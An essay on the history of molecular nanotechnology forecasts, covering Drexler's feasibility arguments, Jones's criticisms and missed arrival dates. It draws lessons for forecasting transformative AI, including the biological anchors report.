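# What the molecular nanotechnology forecasting debates teach AI forecasters

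## What molecular nanotechnology promised

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed manufacturing method in which very small machines would hold reactive molecules, carry them to chosen positions and bond them there. This would let an engineer specify where every atom of a product goes. Other names for the method are molecular manufacturing and atomically precise manufacturing. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Several people forecast arrival dates that have now passed, but nobody has built the technology.

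Today, "nanotechnology" usually refers more broadly to any science or engineering of structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), from carbon nanotubes to the features on computer chips. Most of that work has little to do with machines that place molecules, so "nanoscale technology" is a clearer name for it.

### How an assembler would differ from ordinary chemistry

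Chemists mostly make molecules by mixing reactants in a liquid, where heat keeps the molecules tumbling and some of them collide in the right orientation and with enough energy to react. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described a striking case of this, a virus that forms by itself when biologists mix its parts in a test tube. He compared it to putting the parts of a car in a large box, shaking the box, and finding a finished car inside. The central device in his proposal, the molecular assembler, would work more like the robot arm in a car factory, which picks up one part, brings it to the right spot on the body, fastens it, and goes back for the next.

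Shaking works much better for molecules than for car parts. The virus proteins have matching bumps, hollows and sticky patches, so the right pairs hold together when they collide and the wrong pairs drift apart. But random collision gives a chemist little control over where on a large molecule a reaction happens. In Drexler's example, a chemist wants to replace exactly one of the hundred hydrogen atoms on the surface of a rounded molecule. Small molecules in a stirred liquid can seldom react with that atom alone, but an assembler would select it by position. Forming or breaking chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reactants is called mechanosynthesis.

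### From Feynman's talk to the nanofactory

Histories of the idea often open with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology on December 29, 1959. Most of the printed version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), is about miniaturisation. Feynman calculated that the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin if its text were shrunk 25,000 times. He also suggested making small machines in stages. An operator's levers would drive mechanical hands at a quarter of normal size, those hands would make tools and further hands at a sixteenth, and so on. If each set of hands made ten sets at the next size, six stages would give a million lathes, each about 4,000 times smaller than an ordinary one. Because volume falls with the cube of length, even a billion of these lathes would contain less than 2 percent of the material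 in one full-sized lathe.

Feynman did not turn to the idea of putting individual atoms wherever an engineer might want them until near the end of his talk. As far as he could see, the principles of physics did not rule it out. He placed it "in the great future" and gave no date. He also joked that by the time physicists could build any molecule atom by atom, chemists would have learned to synthesise everything, so the new method would be useless.

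It is doubtful how much Feynman's talk influenced nanotechnology. *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (Toumey, 2008) traced the talk's republications and citations and found that it had a negligible influence on the scientific literature for about twenty years. Interest in it rose sharply only in the early 1990s, after Drexler had popularised the word "nanotechnology" and referred back to Feynman. Most of the nanotechnology researchers whose comments Toumey collected had not read the talk before doing their early work. Being able to cite Feynman as a founder later helped the field's advocates raise money, but the detailed proposal came from Drexler.

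Drexler came across the talk in 1979 and two years later published his own proposal, *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Feynman's machines would have worked down from ordinary size, but Drexler wanted to start from the molecular machines that living cells already contain, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins according to genetic instructions. Biochemists would first learn to design proteins that fold into predictable shapes, then combine them into machines that could hold and position reactive molecules. Those machines would build a second generation out of stiffer material, able to work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures. Drexler expected such production to run without human workers, so that labour costs, including those of making more production equipment, could approach zero. He argued by analogy with cells and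 existing engineering and offered no detailed design. He warned twice that it would be foolish to make light of the time and effort required.

*Engines of Creation* took the idea to general readers five years later. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research and later Drexler's doctoral adviser, wrote the foreword. In the book, the second-generation machines became assemblers, which would follow programmed instructions and "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". Drexler pointed out that assemblers could build more assemblers. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the field, he also wrote that assemblers could not build everything that could exist, and the phrase "universal assemblers" occurs only in a section heading. That heading is partly why readers sometimes thought he meant a machine that could make anything.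 The book also covered artificial intelligence, space settlement, life extension and the preservation of the dead by freezing. Drexler expected the new technology to arrive within ten to fifty years.

Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems*, came out in 1992 and grew out of a course he taught at Stanford and his doctoral thesis at MIT. Its three parts cover the physics of molecular machinery, designs for bearings, gears, computers and manufacturing equipment, and ways to build such things starting from existing chemistry. The book also lays out a complete factory. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes it, small organic molecules would enter in solution, and a mechanism would sort and orient them. Ten stages of progressively larger machines would then join small components into larger ones, until the factory delivered an object of about one kilogram and 20 centimetres. The whole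 cycle would take about an hour. Much of the machinery would consist of "diamondoid", which in this literature means stiff, strongly bonded material similar to diamond (chemists use the word more narrowly, for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons). The science writer Philip Ball, who reviewed the book for *Nature* in 1993, thought, much as Feynman had joked, that chemical methods might reach some of the same aims more directly.

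The factory gradually replaced the assembler as the main picture of the technology. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to promote the idea, gives two reasons in its history: further analysis showed that microscopic self-copying assemblers were far from the most efficient way to manufacture with atomic precision, and the image of swarming artificial microbes put many scientists off. The later version, the nanofactory, would be a desktop machine about the size of a microwave oven. Molecular machinery fixed in place inside it would turn pure industrial chemicals into finished goods. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, regretted not using this picture sooner, and described a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet that would be no more mobile than a desktop printer. The redesign gave up the small machine that copies itself and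 moves about on its own, but it kept most of the economic promise, since a nanofactory could still make the parts of another nanofactory.

### Promises and fears

The promised benefits followed from cheap control over how atoms are arranged. If automated machinery could make both goods and more machinery, a product would cost little more than its raw materials, energy and design. Drexler expected diamond fibre more than fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium, and mechanical computers no bigger than a bacterium. He also expected medical machines that would enter cells and repair them molecule by molecule. The Foresight Institute concluded that such machines could prevent or cure almost every disease and injury, including ageing. Drexler compared the total effect to the industrial revolution, antibiotics and nuclear weapons arriving together.

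That comparison included nuclear weapons because molecular nanotechnology was also expected to be dangerous. The danger that caught the public's attention was "grey goo", the runaway spread of self-copying machines that feed on the natural world. In a passage of *Engines* quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler imagined artificial bacteria that could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He later explained that in 1986 he had feared the public would become so enamoured of the benefits that it would ignore the risks, so he sketched a worst case. Physical law does not forbid this scenario, but by 2004 Drexler considered it an obsolete distraction, because nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator needs when factories that do not copy themselves are simpler and more efficient. He worried more about what people would do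 with the technology on purpose, in a world of economic and strategic competition, such as building new weapons that do not replicate. The Foresight Institute added arms races and the use of the technology by oppressive governments to these concerns.

In 1989 the Foresight Institute held its first research conference, and IBM scientists arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme. From 2001 to 2003 Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued over whether assemblers were possible, and in 2003 President Bush signed a nanotechnology research act. The US National Academies reviewed the federal programme in 2006, and the Foresight Institute and the research organisation Battelle published a technology roadmap in 2007. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry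 went to designers of molecular machines. Drexler released free software for molecular design in 2024. As of December 2026, no assembler or nanofactory existed.

### Why AI forecasters study the episode

In forecasting, a timeline is a prediction of when a technology will arrive, given as a single date or as probabilities spread over many dates. A conditional forecast holds only if some stated condition is met, such as a level of funding. Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit came close to making one in their popular book *Unbounding the Future* (1991). In the chapter *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, they asked whether nanotechnology would take ten years, fifty or a hundred, and answered that it would depend on what people did with their time and resources. A full conditional forecast would have named both the effort and the date. If a forecaster predicts a machine in "twenty years, given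 a large programme" and no programme follows, the machine's absence after twenty years is weak evidence against the forecast. It is also hard to learn anything from a forecast if nobody wrote down its condition.

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to supply a starting probability. The choice of class can largely determine the forecast. Terence Monmaney, who reviewed *Engines of Creation* for the *New York Times* in 1986, compared Drexler's confidence to failed predictions, such as the one that nuclear power would be too cheap to meter. Drexler had chosen a different precedent, genetic engineering, which some geneticists had called impossible in 1959 but which was an industry by the time he wrote.

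Molecular nanotechnology has since become a candidate for the reference class of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In both cases, people forecast very large effects, good and catastrophic, from a technology that did not yet exist, and urged others to prepare for it. Drexler also linked the two ideas from the start, arguing in *Engines* that automated design would speed up the development of molecular tools and that assemblers would make much faster computers.

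Some people worked on both nanotechnology and AI risk. In the 1990s Drexler belonged to the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists, along with the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. When Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, one of his earliest hires was a fellow Extropian, Anders Sandberg, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The institute's list of its books includes both Drexler's *Radical Abundance* (2013), on nanotechnology, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Drexler also turned to AI risk, according to the EA Forum's entry *Eric Drexler*, and in 2019 the institute published his account of general intelligence as a collection of separate AI services.

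The organisations overlapped too. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines website, Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his paper on how to build a general intelligence in May 2000 so that it would be ready for a Foresight Institute gathering. The first post on the Foresight Institute's blog was about that paper. Two months later Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its first stated purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and it later turned to research on AI safety. In 2010 the Foresight Institute devoted a conference to the combination of molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence.

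Because the two groups of forecasters overlapped, the early forecasts of nanotechnology and AI were not independent judgements. If the nanotechnology forecasters had a bad habit of reasoning, they could easily have repeated it when they forecast AI. The overlap doesn't show whether the AI forecasts are right, since people can be wrong about one technology and right about the next, and many current AI forecasters were never involved with nanotechnology.

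What AI forecasters can learn from molecular nanotechnology depends on why the promised machines failed to arrive. Assemblers may be much harder to build than the arguments for them suggested, or governments and companies may never have paid for a serious attempt. Funding and the name "nanotechnology" may have gone to other work. Forecasters may also have lacked any measure of progress they could have used to see that they were off course. Each explanation gives AI forecasters a different warning, or in some cases none, so they need to work out which of these causes are also present in AI.

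## How physical law was used to argue that assemblers are possible

Drexler's case for the assembler is a feasibility argument, which uses known physical law to argue that a device could exist. He started from the molecular machines in living cells and used standard physics to work out whether an artificial machine made of stiffer material could place molecules accurately, make few mistakes and run fast enough to be useful. *Nanosystems* has chapters on scaling laws, positional uncertainty, errors and energy loss before it covers mechanosynthesis. The main calculations are simple enough to redo by hand.

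### The ribosome as an existence proof

In this debate, an existence proof is a working natural example of the kind of machine someone wants to build. Drexler's main example was the ribosome. It takes in a strand of messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene, and joins amino acids in the order that the strand specifies. The chain then folds into a protein, which may be part of another molecular machine. *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) reports that human ribosomes add about two amino acids a second, while tabletop equipment takes about two and a half minutes to form each bond between them. The ribosome is therefore roughly 300 times faster.

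The physicist Richard Jones, one of the most detailed critics of Drexler's designs, acknowledged in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (2008) that the ribosome does what an artificial assembler is supposed to do and proves that "complex nanoassembly is possible".

Drexler's supporters also argued that engineers should be able to do much better than evolution, which built the ribosome from soft molecules by trial and error, because they could design on purpose and use materials as stiff as diamond. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that cells contain recognisable girders, motors, bearings and cables, so machine parts can evidently work at this scale.

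A cell's machines work in water and depend on it. Random collisions with water molecules carry raw materials to them, and many of them work by changing shape. Drexler's mature machines would be rigid and would run in a vacuum. Works in Progress compares this to flight. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but aeroplanes work on different principles, and the flapping machines people have built are far less capable. According to a record published by the physicist Philip Moriarty, one speaker at an August 2005 debate in Nottingham called the cell's machines a "tremendous existence proof" and then immediately asked whether they proved Drexler's version feasible. The ribosome shows only that a molecular machine can build other molecules to instructions. Drexler needed calculations to show that a rigid machine in a vacuum could do it too.

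### Keeping a molecule in place

To control where a reaction happens, an assembler's tool would have to hold a molecule against one site and away from every other site where it could react. *Nanosystems* opens with a list of capabilities that Drexler considered physically possible, and *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) reproduces it. The first item is positioning reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres.

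Heat makes this difficult. Atoms at room temperature never stop vibrating, so the tip of any tool wanders around its intended position. To estimate how far, an engineer can treat the tool as a spring with stiffness kₛ, measured in newtons per metre. Pushing the spring a distance x out of place takes an energy of ½kₛx². Thermal physics gives such a spring an average energy of ½kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.381 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Setting the two energies equal gives the typical spread in position, σ:

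σ = √(kT / kₛ)

Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) uses the same formula and gives 10 newtons per metre as a typical stiffness for diamondoid parts about a nanometre in size. At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing kT by the stiffness and taking the square root gives a spread of about 0.02 nanometres in the tip's position. This is roughly an eighth of the 0.154 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.

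The formula also explains why Drexler wanted diamond. A tool a hundred times softer would have a spread of 0.2 nanometres, more than a bond length, and could not reliably target one atom rather than its neighbour. Drexler accepts that the softer machines he would build first would have this limit. In *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), interview notes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he said that a device made from biological molecules could place building blocks to within about a nanometre but would not be stiff enough to position small molecules accurately.

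### Error rates

A small average spread still leaves occasional large excursions, and a product with billions of atoms gives rare mistakes many chances to happen. At a given temperature, the odds of a process that needs extra energy E fall with the Boltzmann factor, e^(−E/kT). Suppose an engineer wants the wrong reaction to happen only once for every 10¹² correct ones. The wrong reaction must then need more energy than the right one by

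E = kT × ln(10¹²)

At room temperature kT is about 0.0259 electronvolts (a unit of energy convenient for single atoms), and the logarithm is 27.6, so the gap must be about 0.71 electronvolts. That is only about a fifth of the 3.6 electronvolts needed to break a carbon–carbon bond. The assembler arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, so at this error rate about one arm in 250,000 would contain a misplaced atom. At an error rate of one in a million, each arm would contain about four.

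A tool's stiffness can create an energy gap between the right site and a wrong one. Pushing a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre a full bond length off target takes 0.74 electronvolts, which heat will almost never provide. Pushing it half a bond length takes only a quarter as much energy, and the Boltzmann factor rises to about one in 1,300. The tool is therefore extremely reliable if the nearest wrong site is a full bond length away, but much too loose if the molecule can react with the wrong atom from half that distance, unless the chemistry also favours the right site.

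The error rate falls exponentially as the energy gap grows, so each additional 0.06 electronvolts makes errors ten times rarer. This also makes the prediction sensitive to small mistakes in the gap. If a chemist overestimates it by 0.3 electronvolts, the real error rate will be about 100,000 times the calculated one. A committee of the US National Research Council examined *Nanosystems* in 2006 and similarly concluded that error rates, speeds and efficiencies "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence" (quoted in Drexler 2006, *Engines of Creation 2.0*).

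### Why small machines would be fast

Drexler's argument about speed rests on the scaling law that operating frequency is inversely proportional to length. A part that moves at the same speed over a tenth of the distance finishes in a tenth of the time. The same law applies to spinning parts. The stress in a wheel depends on the speed of its rim, so a wheel a million times smaller can turn a million times as often before it breaks. If a one-metre arm completes one movement a second, the corresponding 100-nanometre arm would complete ten million.

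Drexler gave Open Philanthropy a version of this calculation for a factory. A conveyor carrying molecules spaced one nanometre apart at ten centimetres a second would deliver 100 million of them a second for bonding. He divided that by 100 to allow for everything else a factory has to do. He estimated that at the resulting rate of one million operations a second, a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another one in about 1,000 seconds, if it had enough energy and cooling.

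A single device at that speed would be too slow to make anything people could hold. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and placing them at a million a second would take 1.6 billion years. Drexler therefore needed enormous numbers of devices working in parallel, which meant that molecular machines would have to build most of the other molecular machines.

Shrinking a machine also makes it less stiff. A beam half as long, wide and thick is only half as stiff, so it wobbles more from heat, while the atoms it has to place stay the same size. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists this loss of stiffness as a limit on how small one assembler design could become. Another limit is that errors in the pressure signals controlling that design would rise exponentially as it shrank. Designers would have to make an arm small enough to be fast but large enough to be steady. MIT Technology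 Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes an arm about 100 nanometres long and 30 around, with roughly a hundred moving parts.

### Jones's criticism and the reply

In his 2008 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Jones argued that intuitions from ordinary engineering fail inside a living cell. Water there behaves like molasses. Its molecules constantly hit every part, and van der Waals forces, which attract molecules at close range, make parts stick together. Proteins are the stickiest of all, and Jones asked what would stop them from clogging a medical nanorobot's gears. He thought rigid nanomachines might work only in a narrow range of conditions. If they needed low temperatures and a vacuum, he wrote, their economic importance would be "virtually nil".

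According to the magazine's contents page, tiny repair robots "violate the laws of physics". Jones never said so, as the Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* pointed out. He had written in his book *Soft Machines* that he did not think the approach contradicted any physical law, but that its proponents underestimated the problems. Richard Smalley, by contrast, argued that assemblers could not work at all.

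Within days Freitas and Merkle sent the magazine a nine-point letter, which the Foresight Institute printed as *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008). They called several of Jones's items "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". They wrote that the gears would sit inside sealed housings where proteins could not reach them, and that most manufactured objects are made in controlled environments very different from the ones where people use them.

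Jones replied in a 2009 post on his blog Soft Machines, *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, and called that last point fair as far as it went. A computer chip made in an ultra-clean factory can work in a messy office, but only because it is completely sealed and exchanges nothing except electrical signals. A nanorobot would have to exchange molecules with its surroundings, and a nanofactory would have to take in raw materials. Jones had not seen a convincing design for the openings. In an earlier post, *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he noted that supporters pointed to the pumps in cell membranes as a natural precedent. Those pumps depend on being flexible, and they sometimes let the wrong molecule through. A cell can tolerate such errors, but if a factory's filter passed one wrong molecule in a million, a device handling a million molecules a second would receive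 about one contaminant a second.

Jones accepted Drexler's formula for thermal motion. He agreed that an assembler must keep the spread in position smaller than an atom, but wrote that it is not obvious that this is sufficient. Drexler had applied the calculation to the tip of one positioning arm. In a complete machine the mountings, gears and supports also wobble, and Jones wanted simulations of whole mechanisms in which nothing is artificially held still. Rintamaki, who is sympathetic to Drexler, thinks *Nanosystems* had already dealt rigorously with Jones's worries about positional uncertainty. The book does deal with the arm, but that calculation does not cover the rest of the machine.

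Freitas and Merkle also disagreed with Jones about friction. They cited experiments showing that hard surfaces slide over each other with very little friction when their rows of atoms do not line up. Jones agreed that the effect was real but objected that nanoscale diamond parts would be floppier than the solid blocks in which diamond shows its low friction, so energy from the intended motion could turn into heat. He also reported that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low compared with direct simulations of sliding diamond surfaces. He had suggested this flaw, along with a specific calculation to check it against, although the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* states that "no flaws in this analysis have been suggested".

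It was also unclear whether the proposed parts would keep their shape. Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours than atoms inside a solid and often rearrange themselves, and a part a few nanometres across is mostly surface. Freitas and Merkle said that most tiny diamond crystals stay diamond if atoms such as hydrogen cap the loose bonds at the surface. Jones cited quantum calculations in which ideally capped particles of 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres rearranged anyway. On the other side, a commenter on the online essay *The hard limits of hard nanotech* pointed to adamantane, a ten-carbon fragment of diamond capped with hydrogen, which melts at 270°C without turning into graphite. Since some small shapes are stable but others probably are not, engineers would have to calculate or test each part, and some of the shapes in Drexler's drawings might not be usable.

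Jones had written of 15 years of intense research, and in the letter's last point Freitas and Merkle answered that diamondoid machinery had received "zero years" of it. Jones replied that both men had themselves been employed to research the subject, and that more than 1,300 papers had cited the first experiment in moving single atoms. Both sides had a point, because many laboratories had studied closely related physics but nobody had paid for a large programme to build diamondoid machines.

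Jones's case is strongest against medical robots, which would have to work in the warm, sticky fluid he describes. It is weaker against a nanofactory, because water cannot bombard machinery in a vacuum. A factory that runs only in a vacuum could still make valuable goods for use outside it, so its value need not be "virtually nil". But his objections about friction, surfaces and openings would still apply. Jones wrote that none of his objections "amounts to a proof of physical impossibility", but added that something physics allows is not necessarily likely.

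### Four different meanings of "feasible"

Jones and his opponents could agree about physical law and still disagree about assemblers because "feasible" can mean at least four things: that physics permits a device, that engineers can produce a complete design for it, that they can build it starting from the tools they have now, or that they can do so by a particular date. Evidence for one of these claims is not enough to establish the next.

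Drexler's argument is strong on what physics permits. To show that some assembler could exist, he needed only one workable kind of machine, so he could choose the one easiest to analyse, make pessimistic assumptions about it and check that it still worked. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* (Soft Machines, 2004), Jones called *Nanosystems* careful, said it had no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it, and agreed that its proposals did not obviously break physical laws.

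It only partly supports a complete design. Drexler described the capabilities in his opening list as "practically realizable" as well as physically possible, and he worked out some components in detail, but Jones wrote that others were "black boxes". Drexler only outlined the device for letting molecules into the vacuum and the electric motor, for which he chose no materials. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, which tries to fill the gap, describes earlier theory as giving "only incomplete and fragmentary answers" about how anyone would use such devices in practice. Supporters have been open about the missing work. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group around Freitas and Merkle, lists dozens of unsolved problems in *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, and one is whether the small parts in the drawings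 would hold their shape.

Jones noticed a habit of argument that hides this gap. When a critic showed that one scheme would fail, supporters tended to answer that engineers would simply try another. That is a fair defense of the claim that some assembler is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has a design. Each scheme that engineers have to discard also narrows the original promise of a machine that can build almost anything.

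The physics offers almost no guidance on how to build assemblers starting from existing tools, and supporters disagreed about the route. Freitas and Merkle wanted to go directly to diamond, using scanning probe microscopes, which can push single atoms around with a fine tip. Drexler kept to his 1981 plan of starting with protein machines and working towards stiffer ones. He described the choice to Open Philanthropy as a gradient from soft machines, which are difficult to design but fairly simple to make because they assemble themselves, to hard machines, which are simple to design but which nobody can yet make. The designs easiest to analyse on paper, and so easiest to use in a feasibility argument, were therefore the furthest from anything a laboratory could build. Jones could not see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, since the two need incompatible environments and styles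 of design. Drexler suggested introducing mechanical transport while still working in liquid and then gradually using less liquid, but by 2015 he had not written extensively about that step.

The field's later history fits Jones's doubt better than Drexler's hope. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who had been an enthusiast since about 1990, revised his notebook page *Nanotechnology* (1995) in July 2026. He wrote that molecular technology has kept improving, but that even people Drexler inspired ended up working on "wet, stochastic and dirty" systems, closer to chemistry than to clockwork. He still thinks the original idea was worth pursuing.

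The calculations don't show when assemblers would be built, because the formulas include temperature, stiffness, energy and length but not budgets, numbers of researchers or rates of learning. In the third chapter of *Engines of Creation*, "Predicting and Projecting", Drexler separated the question of what future technology could do from the question of when it would arrive, and warned against trying to predict times and costs. Marvin Minsky made a related point in the book's foreword, comparing any attempt to look far ahead to building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning". A reader persuaded by every equation in *Nanosystems* would have had no reason to expect an assembler in 2010 rather than 2110. Works in Progress quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that if the laws of physics permit something, only "not knowing how" can prevent it. Not knowing how can last any length of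 time, so this view doesn't help a forecaster predict a date.

### The brain as an existence proof for AI

The human brain also gives AI forecasters an existence proof. It shows that a physical object can reason, plan, learn new jobs and do science. Evolution produced it without a designer, and it runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence requires neither exotic physics nor enormous power.

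The brain's existence leaves open most of the same questions as the ribosome's. It does not show that a digital computer can do what a brain does at a reasonable cost, how to program one to do so, or when anyone will manage it. But AI researchers are in a better position in one respect, because people judge an AI system by what it does, and a program that can do a scientist's work need not resemble a brain inside. Drexler and his colleagues tied their forecasts to a particular mechanism, rigid machinery that places molecules, so progress with other kinds of molecular machine did little to fulfil them. Jones thought that different and longer routes might still lead to some of the more radical goals.

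The best-known attempt to use the brain to estimate when transformative AI will arrive is the "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020. Scott Alexander reviewed it in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and how quickly developers were gaining access to that much. She measured computation in arithmetic operations, of which training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³.

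Nobody knew how much computation would be enough, so Cotra took a weighted average of several estimates based on biology. Several started from the computing power of a human brain and differed in how long a stretch of activity the system would have to learn from, ranging from seconds to years. The largest, as *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* describes it, counted the computation done by all animals from the first ones with neurons to modern humans. Cotra then projected "effective compute", the amount of computation developers could afford multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms used it. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

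By 2022 Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040. Alexander traces most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. In a 2025 comparison by John Crox, which used measurements from the research group Epoch AI, effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's figures implied about 3.6-fold. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but she had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and their efficiency had roughly tripled each year.

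Cotra's figure came mainly from a single study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70 percent a year. She assumed slower progress than this because she suspected that narrow tests would overstate progress towards a general system. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program had become an easy task. Cotra had acknowledged in the report that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

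Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. Steady growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in about 22 years, and 10.7-fold in about 12. Cotra's model was more complicated, but this calculation shows how much a single growth rate can move a date. Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which gave 2030.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Alexander was too lenient with Cotra, because estimating how much computation a transformative system needs is the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky had also distrusted the anchors at the time, and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so using only the most plausible one barely changes the result, though he admits that this may have been luck.

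The 2030 date cannot settle the dispute, because the event has not happened and agreement with what many forecasters now believe is weaker evidence. But a poor estimate of the compute required might do limited damage to a forecast. When effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about three years. Most of the information about timing in Cotra's report came from the growth rates, while the brain provided a rough estimate of the compute required. Drexler had the ribosome as a biological example, but he had no quantity comparable to compute that was growing steadily towards what an assembler required, so nobody could have done the same calculation for assemblers in 1992.

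### Whether AI has a path from present tools

In 2020 the path to transformative AI was still a conjecture. Cotra assumed that developers could keep training larger neural networks with more computation and that the results would keep improving. Critics could reasonably have objected that nobody had shown how the later steps would work, which was Jones's objection to Drexler's route from soft machines to hard ones.

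Since then developers have taken many of those steps, and each has produced a working system. Alexander finds one notable change of method, around 2024, when developers began letting models do more computation before answering, but he does not think it was the kind of break that Yudkowsky expected. Citing measurements by the evaluator METR, he wrote in February 2026 that models were progressing through tasks that take people hours and had almost reached tasks that take a day. An early language model also did a poor version of what a transformative system would do well, so its developers could see what to improve and could sell it in the meantime. A scanning probe microscope that moves one atom at a time resembles a nanofactory much less than an early language model resembles a transformative system.

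Unlike assemblers, AI has a method that has already taken developers far beyond their earlier tools without making them start again with different ones. The evidence for this method comes from experience, and neither the brain nor physical law guarantees that it will lead to general intelligence. Alexander notes that the people who still give distant dates mostly expect the method to stop producing progress. If it stops, the brain will still show that general intelligence is possible, but forecasters will no longer have a trend for estimating when it will arrive.

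## How assembler dates were set and how they turned out

Forecasters could not derive an arrival date for the assembler from physical law. Some extended a trend in miniaturisation, while others guessed how long a research programme would take or settled on a number because people kept asking for one. Most of their dates have now passed.

### The dates Drexler gave

In the first chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that the new developments would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", which means between 1996 and 2036, so the range has ten years left to run. He described the range, which he had not calculated, as falling within the expected lifetimes of his readers or their families, and used it to argue that waiting to see whether anyone could build assemblers would be dangerous. Some readers later remembered him promising in the book that assemblers would arrive in thirty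 years. That memory could come from the middle of his range, or from a later passage on medicine in which he imagines how a thirty-year-old of 1986 would fare thirty years on.

Two chapters later, Drexler warned against predicting times and costs, using the space shuttle as an example. Engineers knew that it was possible, but they mispredicted its first launch by several years and its cost by billions of dollars. His main historical example was Leonardo da Vinci, who drew workable ball bearings about three hundred years before they came into use and better gear teeth almost two centuries before anyone made them. Drexler found this encouraging, because Leonardo had been right about the machines. But an investor who saw the drawings in 1500 and bet on ball bearings within fifty years would have lost money.

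Drexler expected assemblers much sooner than that because he thought each step towards them would pay for itself and bring the next within reach. He also thought military and commercial competition would keep the work going unless a worldwide catastrophe or worldwide controls stopped it. The ten-to-fifty-year range therefore depended on a forecast about economics and politics.

At a US Senate hearing in 1992, Senator Al Gore asked Drexler what advances to expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology received the kind of support biotechnology had received over the previous decade. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast researchers would solve a series of problems. Then he gave his usual answer, that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. Ten years later the weekly newspaper Creative Loafing wrote that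 Drexler had predicted large-scale applications by 2007, leaving out Gore's assumption about funding and Drexler's hedge.

In 1993 Drexler reached a later date by a different method. In a short piece for *Wired*, which is included in Elon University's database of old predictions, he said that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to molecular size and a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket. Chipmakers did keep shrinking their circuits, but a phone sold in 2015 could compete with roughly one leading supercomputer of 1993. They shrank the circuits by printing finer patterns on silicon with light, which brought nobody much closer to holding a reactive molecule in place. Drexler had extended a trend in the size of what engineers could make, but an assembler depends on how well they can control individual bonds.

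The following year he gave two dates. According to a 2018 Foresight Institute article, Drexler said that people hoping for the benefits of nanotechnology should conservatively plan on waiting 20 years, while people worried that a competitor would get it first should conservatively plan on 10. The two figures are consistent because they guard against different mistakes. It can be worth preparing for a threat within ten years even if it is unlikely to arrive that soon. Because these are planning figures, it would be unfair to score 2004 as a failed prediction. The 20-year figure is easier to judge because Drexler meant it to be late enough to be safe, and it was still too early.

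The same article describes a general reluctance to give dates in the field's first decade, and treats the 1994 statement as about the clearest of that period. Drexler was reluctant, but by 1994 he had already published a range, given senators a number and named a year in a national magazine.

### How others chose their dates

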